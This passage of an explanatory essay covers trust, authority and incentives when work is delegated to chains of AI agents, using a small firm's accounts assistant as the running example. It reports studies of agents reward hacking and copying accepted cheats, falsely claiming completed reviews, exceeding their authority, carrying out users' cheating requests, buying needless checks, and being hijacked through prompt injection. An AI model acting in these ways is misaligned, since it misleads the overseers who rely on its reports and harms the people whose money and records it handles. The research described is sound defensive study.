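Chu and Huang tested how seven language models make such decisions in 324 scenarios. The models' average accuracy per decision ranged from 80.9 to 99.0 per cent.

In 74 of the scenarios, a model could pay to test one of two partners before the work began, knowing that one particular partner might later be replaced. Testing was the best choice in 42 scenarios and a waste of money in the other 32. The models made both kinds of mistake, but needless tests were much more common:

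| Model | Decision accuracy | Needless tests (of 32) | Needless tests with no value even if free | Useful tests skipped (of 42) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 99.0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 93.2% | 26 | 15 | 0 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 91.0% | 13 | 6 | 4 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 90.1% | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 85.0% | 29 | 18 | 2 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 81.0% | 14 | 8 | 5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 80.9% | 21 | 12 | 8 |

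Of the 108 needless tests, 61 could not reduce later costs, so they would have had no value even if free. The other 47 provided useful information but cost more than it was worth. In one scenario, a test cost 0.30 and reduced the expected later loss by 0.046, but every model except GPT-5.6 Sol bought it. All but one of the 108 tests examined the partner that would stay. The models apparently took into account which results would remain relevant, but not whether they were worth the fee.

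Some models also bought too much protection. In one scenario, the best choice after a partner's success was to keep the ordinary contract, and the best choice after a failure was a more expensive contract that rewarded good work. Gemini and Sonnet chose the reward contract after a success and an even more protective one after a failure. Both were right to choose more protection after a failure than after a success, but they started out too cautious.

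Sonnet readily bought separate tests to gain information, but it seldom assigned ordinary work with that aim. In seven matched pairs of scenarios, it bought the worthwhile audit every time but never chose the more informative way to do the first job. The number of checks a model buys is therefore an incomplete measure of how well it judges trust, which is also a reason for caution about Chen's experiment.

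Models can also spend money on the wrong remedy. In one assembly task, two partners each had to do their part well, and help cost the same for either. Sonnet helped the weaker partner, whose chance of success would rise more, but helping the other would have led to a lower total cost, 12.4 units instead of 14.3. The accounts assistant could make the same mistake if it bought B a better matching tool because that would improve B's score the most, when a smaller improvement in C's currency conversion would save the firm more money.

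Chu and Huang told the models the rules, including how likely a partner was to be good, how often good and weak partners succeeded, and what each action cost. In real delegation, an assistant would have to estimate these figures, and could make mistakes that the benchmark does not measure. But extra testing may be more useful in practice than in the benchmark, because a test can reveal that the assumed probabilities are wrong, as the sample of clean invoices could. Each model also played each scenario only once.

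For routine choices, the firm could have an ordinary program compare the cost of each check with its expected benefit, using error rates from work the assistant has already checked. The program should also set aside a small budget for checking random samples, since those error rates may be out of date.

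## Passing work and authority down a chain of agents

The calculations so far give B a single error rate, as if B did all the work itself. But B passes the currency conversion to C, and C may get its exchange rates from another agent. Suppose a chain succeeds only if every agent does its part correctly, each does so 95 per cent of the time, and their failures are independent. A chain of three succeeds 0.95³ of the time, or 86 per cent, and a chain of ten only 60 per cent. For a chain of ten to succeed 95 per cent of the time, each agent would have to be right 99.5 per cent of the time.

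Failures are seldom independent, since a blurred scan that confuses B may also confuse C. The chain succeeds 95 per cent of the time if the three agents always fail on the same jobs, and 85 per cent if no two ever fail on the same job. For ten agents, the range is 50 to 95 per cent. These limits hold only if each agent is as reliable in the chain as it was when the assistant tested it alone, and two experiments from November 2026 suggest that it may not be.

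*Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent* (2026) tested a strong model on a store of files that included a forgery. When the model opened the forged file itself, it noted that the file's origin was missing and almost never adopted the false claim. When a weaker sub-agent read the files and reported back, only 96 of 180 reports mentioned the missing origin, and the strong model adopted the claim 75 times. A sub-agent running on the same strong model added no errors, so delegation alone was not the cause. The missing warnings probably explain the errors, but this is unproven because the experiment did not control what the reports left out. B could make the same mistake if C sent it a column of euro amounts without mentioning that the rates had no source.

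### Cheating that spreads

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents to test whether agents pick up cheating from one another. The agents received programming problems in which one of the visible tests expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed that test. Their instructions were to stop and report such a problem, and not to write code that recognised a test and returned whatever answer it expected. Agents in teams could open a shared record of their teammates' code. In most experiments, the record labelled code "accepted" if it passed the visible tests and "rejected" otherwise.

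Agents working alone cheated 7 per cent of the time. In teams, 94 per cent of the agents that saw an accepted cheat also cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work. A third of team agents cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty and they had no example to follow. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the instructions saying that the system accepted code that passed the visible tests. Of 68 single agents given that sentence, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents that were not given it.

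Suppose four agents work in turn, and each cheats 7 per cent of the time, or 94 per cent of the time after seeing an accepted cheat. If they cheated independently at the 7 per cent rate, all four would cheat in about one in 42,000 runs. If each agent after the first sees an accepted cheat whenever the one before it cheated, all four will cheat in about one in 17 runs.

Rejecting a cheat did not stop other agents from copying it. When the record showed that an audit had reversed a cheat's acceptance, copying fell from 96 to 68 per cent. In another experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them also cheated. Agents may treat acceptance as permission, which would explain why the label matters. Rejected cheats may still spread because they show other agents a method that works. Warnings from honest teammates helped most when they came early.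 After a warning in the team chat, 20 per cent of agents cheated if the cheat had no label, compared with 82 per cent if the system had already accepted it.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the unlabelled code of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round. Among the others, 44 per cent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest. Over the next three rounds, the share that cheated rose from 11 to 30 per cent, but it reached only 12 per cent when planted honest agents warned their neighbours. When the agents moved to a second problem, none cheated.

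Seeing one accepted cheat raised the rate of cheating from 9 to 86 per cent for GPT-4.1 and from 17 to 58 per cent for GPT-5.6-terra, but Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Most of the experiments used a single model, GPT-5.6-luna, and most began with a cheat that Vaid had planted. Every task also had a test that no honest solution could pass, which is probably rare in ordinary work.

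It can happen in bookkeeping, though. Suppose the firm's software accepts any ledger that balances, but one payment is missing from the bank file. Only a dishonest agent can make the ledger balance, by inventing an entry. If that entry is then marked "accepted" in a log that other agents read, they may invent entries too. Vaid recommends accepting work only after it passes hidden tests. The firm could compare new entries with the bank's records before adding them to the log.

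### Credit and blame when a sub-agent fails

If C uses an old exchange rate and B's matches come out wrong, the assistant has to decide whose record the error should count against. With few exceptions, trust models don't cover this case because they assume that the agent that receives a task also carries it out, as *Revisiting MAB based approaches to recursive delegation* (2023) notes. Burnett and Oren took up the problem in *Sub-delegation and Trust* (2012).

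Suppose the assistant has eight good jobs and two bad ones on record for B, and nothing for C. It could enter the new failure in the beta model in several ways:

| Who takes the blame | Estimate for B | Estimate for C |
|---|---|---|
| B alone | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| C alone | 0.75 | 0.33 |
| Half each | 0.72 | 0.40 |

The assistant should count a full failure against C as a converter and against B as a supplier of finished matches, but leave B's record for its own matching unchanged. Blaming only C would let B keep a good record by passing every hard job to agents it can discard, and blaming only B would leave C looking like any other newcomer. Splitting the blame would avoid both problems, but it assumes that there is a fixed amount to share out. A trust record exists to predict future work, and one failure can lower expectations for several kinds of work. The assistant can assign credit in the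 same way. If C converts every invoice correctly, the assistant learns that B can find a good converter, but not whether B could do the conversion itself.

The assistant must also judge how well B chooses sub-agents. Suppose sub-agents chosen by a careful delegator fail 5 per cent of the time and those chosen by a careless one fail 30 per cent of the time. If the assistant initially puts the chance that B is careless at 20 per cent, one failure by C raises it to 60 per cent. But if B's log shows that it first tested C on 50 old conversions and C got 48 right, B was careful and probably unlucky. The log may also show that B gave C the wrong date, in which case C did what B asked. Tomašev and colleagues similarly want audits to distinguish an agent's failure to carry out a task from a malicious instruction it received.

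If the assistant cannot see past B, it can judge B only by the final result. *Revisiting MAB based approaches to recursive delegation* tests *multi-armed bandit* algorithms, such as the upper confidence bound method, for choosing whom to delegate to when tasks can be passed on. The assistant could use one to choose B, and B could use another to choose C, without either knowing what happens further down the chain. But B may do worse while it tries out sub-agents, so the assistant may give up on B just before its results improve.

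### Authority and the "speaks for" relation

To match the invoices, B also needs *authority*, meaning that the bank's system and the ledger will carry out its requests. Authority is separate from trust. The assistant may trust B and still give it no access to the bank, or give access to an agent it distrusts. A valid credential shows that someone gave B permission, but it is no evidence that B is competent at matching invoices or willing to do it carefully.

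Abadi, Burrows, Lampson and Plotkin introduced a logic of authority in *A Calculus for Access Control in Distributed Systems* (1993). "X says s" means that X makes the statement or request s, whether or not s is true or wise. "X speaks for Y" means anything X says counts as if Y had said it. Under a *hand-off* rule, if Y says that X speaks for Y, X speaks for Y.

Suppose the assistant asks the bank for the payment file and presents a certificate signed with the owner's cryptographic key. The bank's system can reason as follows:

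1. The key speaks for the owner, according to the bank's records.
2. The key says that the assistant speaks for the owner. The signed certificate establishes this.
3. The owner says that the assistant speaks for the owner, by steps 1 and 2.
4. The assistant speaks for the owner, by the hand-off rule.
5. The assistant says "send the payment file".
6. The owner says "send the payment file", by steps 4 and 5.

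The owner may see the file, so the bank sends it.

Unlike trust, the "speaks for" relation passes down the chain. If C speaks for B, B speaks for the assistant, and the assistant speaks for the owner, then C speaks for the owner. C could order the bank to pay any supplier, and the bank would treat the order as the owner's, even though the owner has never heard of C. To help prevent this, Abadi and colleagues also define requests by "the assistant for the owner", which keep both names. The bank can then let the owner make payments but let the assistant, acting for the owner, only read files.

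### The confused deputy

An agent can also misuse its authority by mistake. Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) describes a compiler on a shared computer. The compiler had permission to write in the directory that held the billing records, because it stored usage statistics there. Users could name a file for its debugging output. One user gave the name of the billing file, and the compiler overwrote the records. The user had no permission to change them, but the compiler used its own permission to carry out the request.

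Language models are especially prone to this mistake because they receive data and instructions as the same kind of text. Suppose C returns the converted amounts with a note that a supplier's bank details have changed. If B has permission to edit supplier records, it may update them. The system would allow the edit because B's credential is valid, and the firm's next payment to that supplier would go to a thief. Security researchers call planting such instructions *prompt injection*.

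One remedy is a *capability*, a token that identifies a resource and grants permission to use it. Hardy's user would have had to give the compiler a capability for the output file, and could not have given it one for the billing records. Similarly, B could carry out C's requests only with permissions that C held.

Banning sub-delegation would not remove the danger, because B could still share its password with C or pass on C's requests as its own. Karp (2026) opposes such bans in *Blocking Delegation is an Anti-pattern*.

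### Passing on only a subset of permissions

A safer approach is to let B delegate, but only within limits that tighten at each link. Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, gives the rule

permissions received = delegator's permissions ∩ permissions for the role,

where ∩ keeps only what appears on both lists. A program outside the language models calculates the result, so no agent can talk its way into more. In the accounts example, B's role description includes a permission it should not have, and so does C's:

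| Party | Permissions for its role | Permissions it receives |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | – | Read invoices, read bank file, propose entries, post entries, pay suppliers |
| Assistant | Read invoices, read bank file, propose entries, post entries | All four |
| B | Read invoices, read bank file, propose entries, pay suppliers | Read invoices, read bank file, propose entries |
| C | Read invoices, post entries | Read invoices |

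B cannot pay suppliers because the assistant had no such permission to pass on. For the same reason, C cannot post entries to the ledger.

Some tokens enforce this rule cryptographically. If B holds a token called a *macaroon*, it can add a restriction, such as "dollar and yen invoices only", and calculate a new signature from the old signature and the restriction. B then gives C the token with the new signature in place of the old one. C can add further restrictions in the same way, but it cannot remove B's because it cannot recover the old signature.

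Permissions can also be dangerous in combination. An agent that may read confidential documents and send email outside the firm can leak the documents without exceeding either permission. Muruaga's system therefore keeps a list of prohibited combinations and compares each request with what has already happened in the session. Agents further down the chain inherit the whole list and cannot remove anything from it.

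Muruaga also gives the chain a budget for potential damage, and proves that the damage an agent could do never increases from one link to the next. The proof requires that the limit can only fall and that everything already used counts against it. For example, if the assistant may spend €5,000 and has spent €2,000, it can give B a limit of at most €3,000. If it also gives another agent a €3,000 limit, both agents have to draw on the same balance, or together they could spend €6,000.

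To test the permission system separately from the model's judgement, Muruaga assumed that an attacker already controlled the model and inserted the attacker's action after the first legitimate one. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of attacks on agents, the success rate for data theft fell to zero from between 75 and 100 per cent, depending on the type of work. Checking each action against the declared purpose of the task reduced destructive actions from 38.6 to 4.0 per cent and manipulation from 90.5 to 12.1 per cent. The system also blocked some useful work, reducing the agents' usefulness by 8.6 percentage points in one setting and 13.9 in another. Muruaga does not claim to prevent bad choices within an agent's permissions, such as C converting the invoices at last month's rates.

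### Vouching for a sub-agent's work

The assistant could ask B to check C's conversions and sign an attestation that they are correct. It would then rely on B's ability to check conversions, and B's record of matching invoices is little evidence of that. The assistant can test this ability by sending B a practice batch with 20 planted errors. If B finds 18, the beta model estimates that B catches 86 per cent of errors. If B then reports correcting 19 errors in C's 400 conversions, C probably made about 22, so about three remain.

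This estimate assumes that C's real errors are as easy to find as the planted ones. B might catch every misplaced decimal point but miss a rate that is one day old, especially if both agents run on the same model. B may also check less carefully when it does not expect a test. The signature proves who issued the attestation and that nobody has altered it since, but it does not prove that B did the check. Smyth and colleagues found that agents often claim to have completed reviews when they have not.

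Longer chains require further evidence. If C has passed some conversions to agent D and checked them itself, B has to judge whether C is a good checker. The assistant's practice batch measured only how well B finds wrong conversions, not how well B judges other checkers.

The assistant can avoid some of these problems by requiring B to send C's original results along with the attestation, and then recalculating 20 randomly chosen conversions from published rates. If one conversion in ten is still wrong, the assistant will find at least one error 88 per cent of the time, whatever B has signed.

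### Identity standards in late 2026

Many organisations still let agents log in as people. The OpenID Foundation (2026), which maintains a widely used standard for logging in, warned the US standards agency NIST that this makes an agent's actions indistinguishable from the person's in every log. Members of its group reported that AI assistants at private equity firms use partners' credentials to examine possible mergers, and that insurers' agents decide claims while logged in as human adjusters. If B logged in as the owner and paid the wrong supplier, an investigator could not tell from the bank's records which of them had made the payment.

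*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025), by South and colleagues, proposed a framework that lets users give agents limited authority. According to a Stanford Digital Economy Lab summary, the framework also maintains a clear chain of accountability. Standards bodies are now working on the same problem. In a February 2026 draft, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, NIST asked how firms should identify agents and which standards needed to change. The draft received more than 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026).

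In August, NIST's *Back to the Future* recommended giving each agent its own identity, tied to the person or system that operates it, and narrow, short-lived credentials. Much of this is already possible with OAuth, a standard that lets a user give one program limited access to another. A newer specification, Transaction Tokens, is designed to carry authority down a chain of agents and narrow it along the way. NIST continued the series in October with a post on identity management, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026).

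The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets technical standards for the internet, discussed agents at its latest meeting in San Francisco, in sessions on OAuth, identities for running programs, and ways to trace delegation. *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (Flanagan, 2026) reports a debate about whether an identifier refers to a piece of software or to one running copy of it. The distinction matters for sub-agents because two copies of B may be working for different clients with different permissions. Flanagan points out that knowing which software made a request is little help in deciding whether to allow it. She also worries that a detailed record of delegation would expose the user. For example, an agent's instructions for booking a flight could reveal a medical condition and a job interview that the user's employer does not know about.

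OAuth has an extension that can record each agent in a chain, but Muruaga notes that it does not calculate narrower permissions at each link. *Delegation Without Trust* (Dantuluri and Sundi, 2026) compared nine standards and token designs with eight security requirements and found that none met them all. Macaroons, for instance, can narrow permissions but do not fully prevent a thief from using a stolen token. Dantuluri and Sundi work for VotalAI, which sells a product to fill this gap, so they have an interest in finding one, but others can check their comparison because it is based on public specifications.

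They also report that three popular toolkits for building agents, LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen, do not limit delegated authority by default. They tested only LangGraph and inspected the code of the other two. None is presented as an authorization system, so a firm that uses one has to add its own controls.

Dantuluri and Sundi's figures for their own solution need more caution. In their simulation, a hijacked sub-agent could take an average of 1.5 actions with their controls and all 8,100 without them. This difference follows almost directly from the simulation's design, because the uncontrolled agent held every permission and the controlled one held only those for its task. The simulation does not test how well a real firm would work out which permissions each task needs, which it would have to do to use these controls.

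## What the human principal can rely on

The owner never deals with B or C. She asks the assistant to close the month's accounts, and it returns a set of statements with a note that they are correct. She can check some of the work herself and try to give the assistant a reason to do the rest carefully.

### Hidden action and hidden information

*Hidden information* is what an agent knows about itself before it takes a job, such as how often it makes mistakes, and *hidden action* is what it does afterwards, while nobody is watching. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) illustrates hidden information with a seller who knows that a used car is defective, and hidden action with an employee who puts in little effort. The paper argues that economists' principal-agent model fits AI agents because a supervising agent seldom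 sees everything its sub-agents have read, and because language models have pursued goals of their own in simulations.

For the owner, hidden information is mostly about how competent the assistant is, and hidden action is mostly about how willing it is to do the task. A language model does not get tired, so "effort" needs another meaning. *Contracting for LLM Delegation* (2026) defines it as the choice of model and the number of tokens spent on the task. A company that runs the assistant for a fixed fee keeps whatever it saves by using a cheaper model or fewer tokens.

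Suppose the assistant should recheck a sample of B's matches every month, and its operator saves €30 by leaving this out. The accounts look the same either way. If the owner finds out, she ends the contract, which costs the operator €150 in future profit. As with a deposit, honest work pays if

chance of getting caught × loss if caught > gain from shirking,

so she has to catch a skipped recheck more than one time in five. The economist Gary Becker analysed crime in this way in 1968. Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, apply the same reasoning to an AI agent that solves problems and a second one that audits it.

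Audits also cost money. Suppose an audit costs the owner €40, always reveals a skipped recheck, and saves her €200 in errors when it finds one. Auditing is worthwhile only if the operator shirks in more than one month in five. If the operator were always honest, she would stop auditing, and it would then start to shirk. The only equilibrium is for the operator to be honest in 80 per cent of months and for her to audit in 20 per cent. A harsher penalty changes only how often she audits. If losing the contract cost the operator €300, she would audit in 10 per cent of months, but the operator would still shirk in 20 per cent, because at that rate the expected savings from an audit equal its cost.

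She can do better by committing in advance. If she announces that a random draw will trigger an audit in one month in four, and keeps to it, the agent never gains by shirking. The audits cost her €10 a month on average, compared with €40 for audits and undetected errors together in the balance above. Keeping to the plan is hard because every audit will find nothing, so she might do better to put it in a contract with an outside accountant.

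### Whether AI agents respond to incentives

The formal model describes the operator fairly well because the operator loses money when a contract ends, but the language model behind the assistant has no money to lose. Agarwal and colleagues say that an AI agent has an incentive only when its training makes some behaviour more likely, whether or not the agent reasons about rewards. They reduced a small model's hallucinations on programming tests by up to 52 per cent by adjusting the rewards of a solver and an auditor during training. The owner cannot retrain the assistant, though, and can only promise rewards or threaten penalties in her instructions.

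Su (2026), in *Incentive-Responsive Agents*, tested such a promise on 60 office tasks, such as finding a free slot in several calendars. With a neutral prompt, a small model completed 90 per cent of them. When the prompt said that its continued employment and a bonus (which did not exist) depended on success, it completed 87 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Sending the more valuable tasks to a stronger model, with more tokens and a second attempt after a failure, raised the figure to 100 per cent at nearly five times the cost. But the small model already solved every task in three of the four categories, so only the 15 scheduling tasks could show any effect.

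Models respond more clearly when a game spells out their payoffs. In *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Malenfant (2026) had an agent choose between a sure reward of 0.35 and investigating a hazard that threatened its partner. Investigating reduced the agent's payoff by *k* but made the team succeed, which was worth α to the agent. A self-interested agent should investigate only if α is greater than 0.35 + *k*. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 and Nemotron-3 Ultra switched to investigating within about 0.03 of that threshold on average. Claude Fable 5 investigated in 98 per cent of the cases where doing so lowered its payoff, although it had answered every question about the payoffs correctly.

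That generosity did not hold when the partner was another live model instead of a script. Fable 5 then investigated 56 per cent of the time when investigating was free and 6 per cent when it cost 0.15. Its behaviour in one version of the game was a poor predictor of its behaviour in the other.

Threats also have uneven effects. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) reports that a reminder that cheating can be caught reduced cheating by the model Kimi K3 from 95 to 43 per cent, but had no effect on DeepSeek and Qwen, the two models that had mentioned deterrence most often when refusing to cheat earlier in the study. People also do not always respond to penalties as Becker's theory predicts. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) cites a study of daycare centres in which a fine for late pickups increased lateness, because parents treated the fine as payment for permission to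 be late.

The owner should therefore direct penalties at the operator, for example through a deposit like those tested in agent markets, and base them on work that somebody has checked. In a simulation by Su, a bonus for every claimed success left the true success rate at about 55 per cent, because the simulated agent could collect the bonus without succeeding.

### Several owners, each with an agent

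So far the owner's only worry has been her own assistant. But the assistant also deals with agents that work for her suppliers, and she can lose money even if all of them serve their principals perfectly. Sourbut, Hammond and Wood (2024), in *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games*, study situations in which several principals each have one agent and the agents then interact. They distinguish problems of *control*, in which an agent fails its own principal, from problems of *cooperation*, in which the agents fail to work well together. Either can come from a lack of alignment or a lack of capability, which gives four measures, each running from 0 to 1:

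| | Alignment | Capability |
|---|---|---|
| Individual | How closely an agent's preferences match its principal's | How much of what it could gain, given the others' choices, an agent does gain |
| Collective | How closely the agents' preferences match one another | How far the agents get from the worst stable outcome towards the best total |

In one example, two self-driving cars can each take a motorway or a coast road. A car might take the motorway because it prioritises speed while its passenger wants the view, which is a failure of individual alignment, or because it miscalculates the best route, which is a failure of individual capability. Both cars might also take the motorway and cause a jam, either because they cannot plan together or because each is trying to get the empty road for itself.

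Individual capability compares an agent's result with the best and worst it could have achieved, given what the other agents do. If the assistant could earn the owner between €10 and €60 and earns €50, its capability is 0.8. An outcome is *stable*, or a Nash equilibrium, if no agent could do better by changing only its own choice.

Suppose the firm and a supplier disagree about 20 invoices, and each side's agent can settle quickly or contest every item. The first amount in each cell is the owner's gain and the second is the supplier's:

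| | Supplier's agent settles | Supplier's agent contests |
|---|---|---|
| **Assistant settles** | €60, €60 | €10, €90 |
| **Assistant contests** | €90, €10 | €20, €20 |

The assistant gains more for the owner by contesting, whatever the supplier's agent does, and the supplier's agent is in the same position. Two faithful and capable agents will therefore both contest, so each principal gets €20 instead of €60, and a more loyal assistant would not help.

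Sourbut and colleagues prove a limit on the principals' average loss compared with the best possible outcome:

loss ≤ M + r × [(w₀ − w_ε) + (1 − CC) × (w* − w₀)] + R.

M depends on how far the agents' preferences differ from their principals', and is zero if the preferences are the same. The best possible average payoff is w*. The average payoff in the worst stable outcome is w₀ if the agents make no mistakes and w_ε at their actual level of capability. CC is collective capability. The factor r converts the agents' payoffs into the principals', and R corrects for agents that give the principals' interests the wrong relative weights.

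In the invoice dispute, M and R are zero, r is 1, w* is 60, and both w₀ and w_ε are 20. If the agents cannot cooperate at all, CC is zero and the limit is €40, which is exactly what each principal loses. If they could agree to settle half the invoices, which would get them halfway from 20 to 60, CC would be 0.5 and the limit would be €20.

The loss can be much larger than in this example, where the principals lose half (40 out of 80) of the range from the worst to the best payoffs in the table. If settling together paid €99 each, contesting alone €100, settling alone nothing, and contesting together €1 each, both agents would still contest, and the principals would lose 98 per cent of the range. Sourbut and colleagues prove that the share lost can be arbitrarily close to 100 per cent, even when each agent is perfectly aligned with its principal and perfectly capable.

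Even with better cooperation, no outcome gives both the owner and the supplier the €90 each would most like. A second bound shows that the gap between what the players most want and what they can jointly get shrinks as their preferences become more alike.

In random games with about ten outcomes, principals did better as each of the four measures rose, and alignment mattered more than capability. The bounds became looser in larger games. The theory also assumes that principals cannot act for themselves, but the owner can phone the supplier and agree that both agents will split any disputed amount under €200.

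### How well people judge their agents

A person's trust is *calibrated* when it matches the agent's actual reliability at the task. The usual reference is John Lee and Katrina See's *Trust in Automation* (2004), which *Task-Aware Delegation Cues for LLM Agents* (Gu, 2026) cites on the harm from miscalibrated trust. Too much trust leads to *misuse*, as when the owner signs accounts she should have read, and too little leads to *disuse*, as when she redoes work that was already correct.

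*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) notes that people's calibration often lags behind a system's true performance, so the owner's judgement will often be out of date. It also describes a classic view that people delegate when they trust the system more than themselves. On that view, an owner who underrates her own bookkeeping may rely on a mediocre assistant. Tomašev and colleagues add that people can quickly withdraw trust after an unexpected error.

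Asking the owner how much she trusts the assistant would not settle whether she relies on it too much, because reported trust and actual reliance can diverge (*Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, 2026). *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI* (2026) therefore measures what people delegate over repeated use, and finds patterns of oversight that trust ratings only partly reveal. The owner could similarly record which statements she approves without opening and compare them with the errors that later turn up.

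Explanations from an AI assistant can make people rely more on its advice without making their joint decisions more accurate, especially when the advice is wrong, according to earlier research reviewed in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026). Making people think before they accept an answer reduces this over-reliance, but they find it less convenient. In another study from the same review, 248 people used an agent for everyday tasks such as booking flights. How well they calibrated their trust depended partly on the quality of the agent's plan and on their own involvement in carrying it out.

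Gu proposes showing people how reliable a model is on each type of task. The system sorts requests into 30 task types, shows how often people preferred each model's answers on that type, and adds a second model as an auditor for types where comparisons often end in a tie. Sorting requests this way improved predictions of which answer people would prefer. But people can prefer a fluent wrong answer, and Gu did not test whether seeing this information helps people judge when to rely on a model.

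Even a well-calibrated owner has limited time. Management researchers use the term *span of control* for the number of workers one manager can supervise, and Tomašev and colleagues say designers need to establish how many agents one expert can oversee without excessive fatigue or error.

### When the principal cheats

The owner's own honesty can also change when she delegates. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, studied this in 13 experiments. In the first study, 597 people in the United States saw ten die rolls and earned one cent for each point they reported, so they could make money by reporting higher numbers. Some reported the rolls themselves. The others delegated the reporting to a simple program in one of three ways. A second study, with 801 people, let them choose whether to delegate, and about half did.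 The results were almost the same:

| How people reported | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported the rolls themselves | 95% |
| Wrote a rule for each number | about 75% |
| Chose example data to train the program | about 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | about 15% |

To cheat with rules, people had to write down the lie, such as "report a six when the die shows a two". With the dial, they could ask for profit and leave the method to the program. Köbis and colleagues conclude that people cheat more readily when they do not have to state explicitly what they want.

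The figure for the dial needs careful interpretation because the researchers counted only one of its seven settings as honest. Someone who moved it one notch from accuracy counted as a partial cheat. The main results still held when the researchers measured the size of the false reports instead, and when they changed the labels on the dial.

A third study used written instructions, as the owner does. About a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, whether people were writing to another person or to a machine. In a fourth study, people declared their earnings for a 35 per cent tax that went to the Red Cross. They asked machines to declare slightly less of their income than they asked human agents to declare, 82.9 against 85.0 per cent. In these two studies, human agents carried out only about 25 to 40 per cent of the requests for full cheating, although refusing cost them money.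 Four language models carried out about 95 per cent of such requests in the die game and 60 per cent in the tax game.

The models were GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all long since replaced, so current models may refuse more often. Reminders about honesty helped to varying degrees. The most effective was an explicit ban on misreporting the thing in question, placed at the end of the user's instructions, but a dishonest owner would have no reason to add one.

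Delegation can make people less selfish. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* finds this effect in a game where group members contribute to avoid a shared loss, though it also describes an earlier experiment in which people could choose who would divide money on their behalf and tended to choose agents that gave the least away.

Suppose the owner tells the assistant to "make the quarter look as good as possible". A human bookkeeper might object, and the owner would then have to say whether she wanted false figures. If the assistant instead moves next month's sales into this month, she can tell herself that she never asked for it. An open goal helps an honest owner when the agent finds a better method, but it also gives a dishonest owner an excuse. A bank that lends based on the accounts therefore has to consider the owner's instructions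 as well as the assistant's reliability.

### When an agent should ask first

An honest owner still cannot foresee every decision. She needs the assistant to ask her about the ones it should not make alone, but not about everything. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) tested ten models on 156 short scenarios in which the model could act, ask for permission, ask for a missing fact or refuse. Most scenarios came in matched pairs that differed in one feature. In one pair, a user asks an agent to clean up a downloads folder. The agent would move a file to the trash, where it stays for 30 days, in one version and delete it permanently in the other.

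Three computer-science students judged what the agent should do. The models agreed with the majority in 51 to 73 per cent of scenarios. GPT-5.6 Sol acted in 55 per cent of the cases where the students would have held back, compared with 20 per cent for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite.

Agreement with the students was a poor measure of judgement. A crude rule that looked for risky words agreed with them 69 per cent of the time, more often than eight of the ten models did, but its decision changed in only 9 of the 48 matched pairs. Flash-Lite agreed with the students more often than any other model, yet raising the stakes never changed how often it chose to act. Rewording or reformatting the question without changing its meaning changed how often one small model acted by 52.5 percentage points, but the change for Claude Opus 4.8 was only 4.2 points.

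The most worrying difference appeared when the models had to do the tasks themselves. In a simulated workspace with tools, every model asked permission less often than it had when judging a proposed action:

| Model | Asked when judging an action | Asked when doing the task |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 47.5% | 4.2% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 40.0% | 6.7% |

The cause is uncertain because the two settings differed in several ways. In the workspace, for instance, the models had to come up with the action themselves, and the prompt did not mention permission. The scenarios were also invented, and the students were unanimous on only about half of them. Even so, the owner should not assume that an assistant will stop and ask just because it says it would. Pochampally also describes *AuthorizationBench*, a set of 286 tasks based on real cases of agents exceeding their authority. Agents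 exceeded their authority in 10.5 to 26.6 per cent of runs, and those that asked first did so less often.

An agent's question helps only if the principal's answer fits it. When an agent asked only for permission and was told "yes", it went ahead in 117 of 120 cases. When it asked about timing, the same answer led it to act only a third of the time. If an agent asks whether to pay a supplier today or on Friday, for example, the principal has to name a day.

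Clear rules worked much better than leaving the decision to the model. Three models that received a written policy chose correctly between acting and asking at least 97 per cent of the time, and their only errors were unnecessary questions. The owner could write that the assistant must ask before it pays a new supplier, deletes a record or changes a closed month. She should also make the assistant unable to send payments until she approves them, so that she doesn't lose money if it fails to ask.
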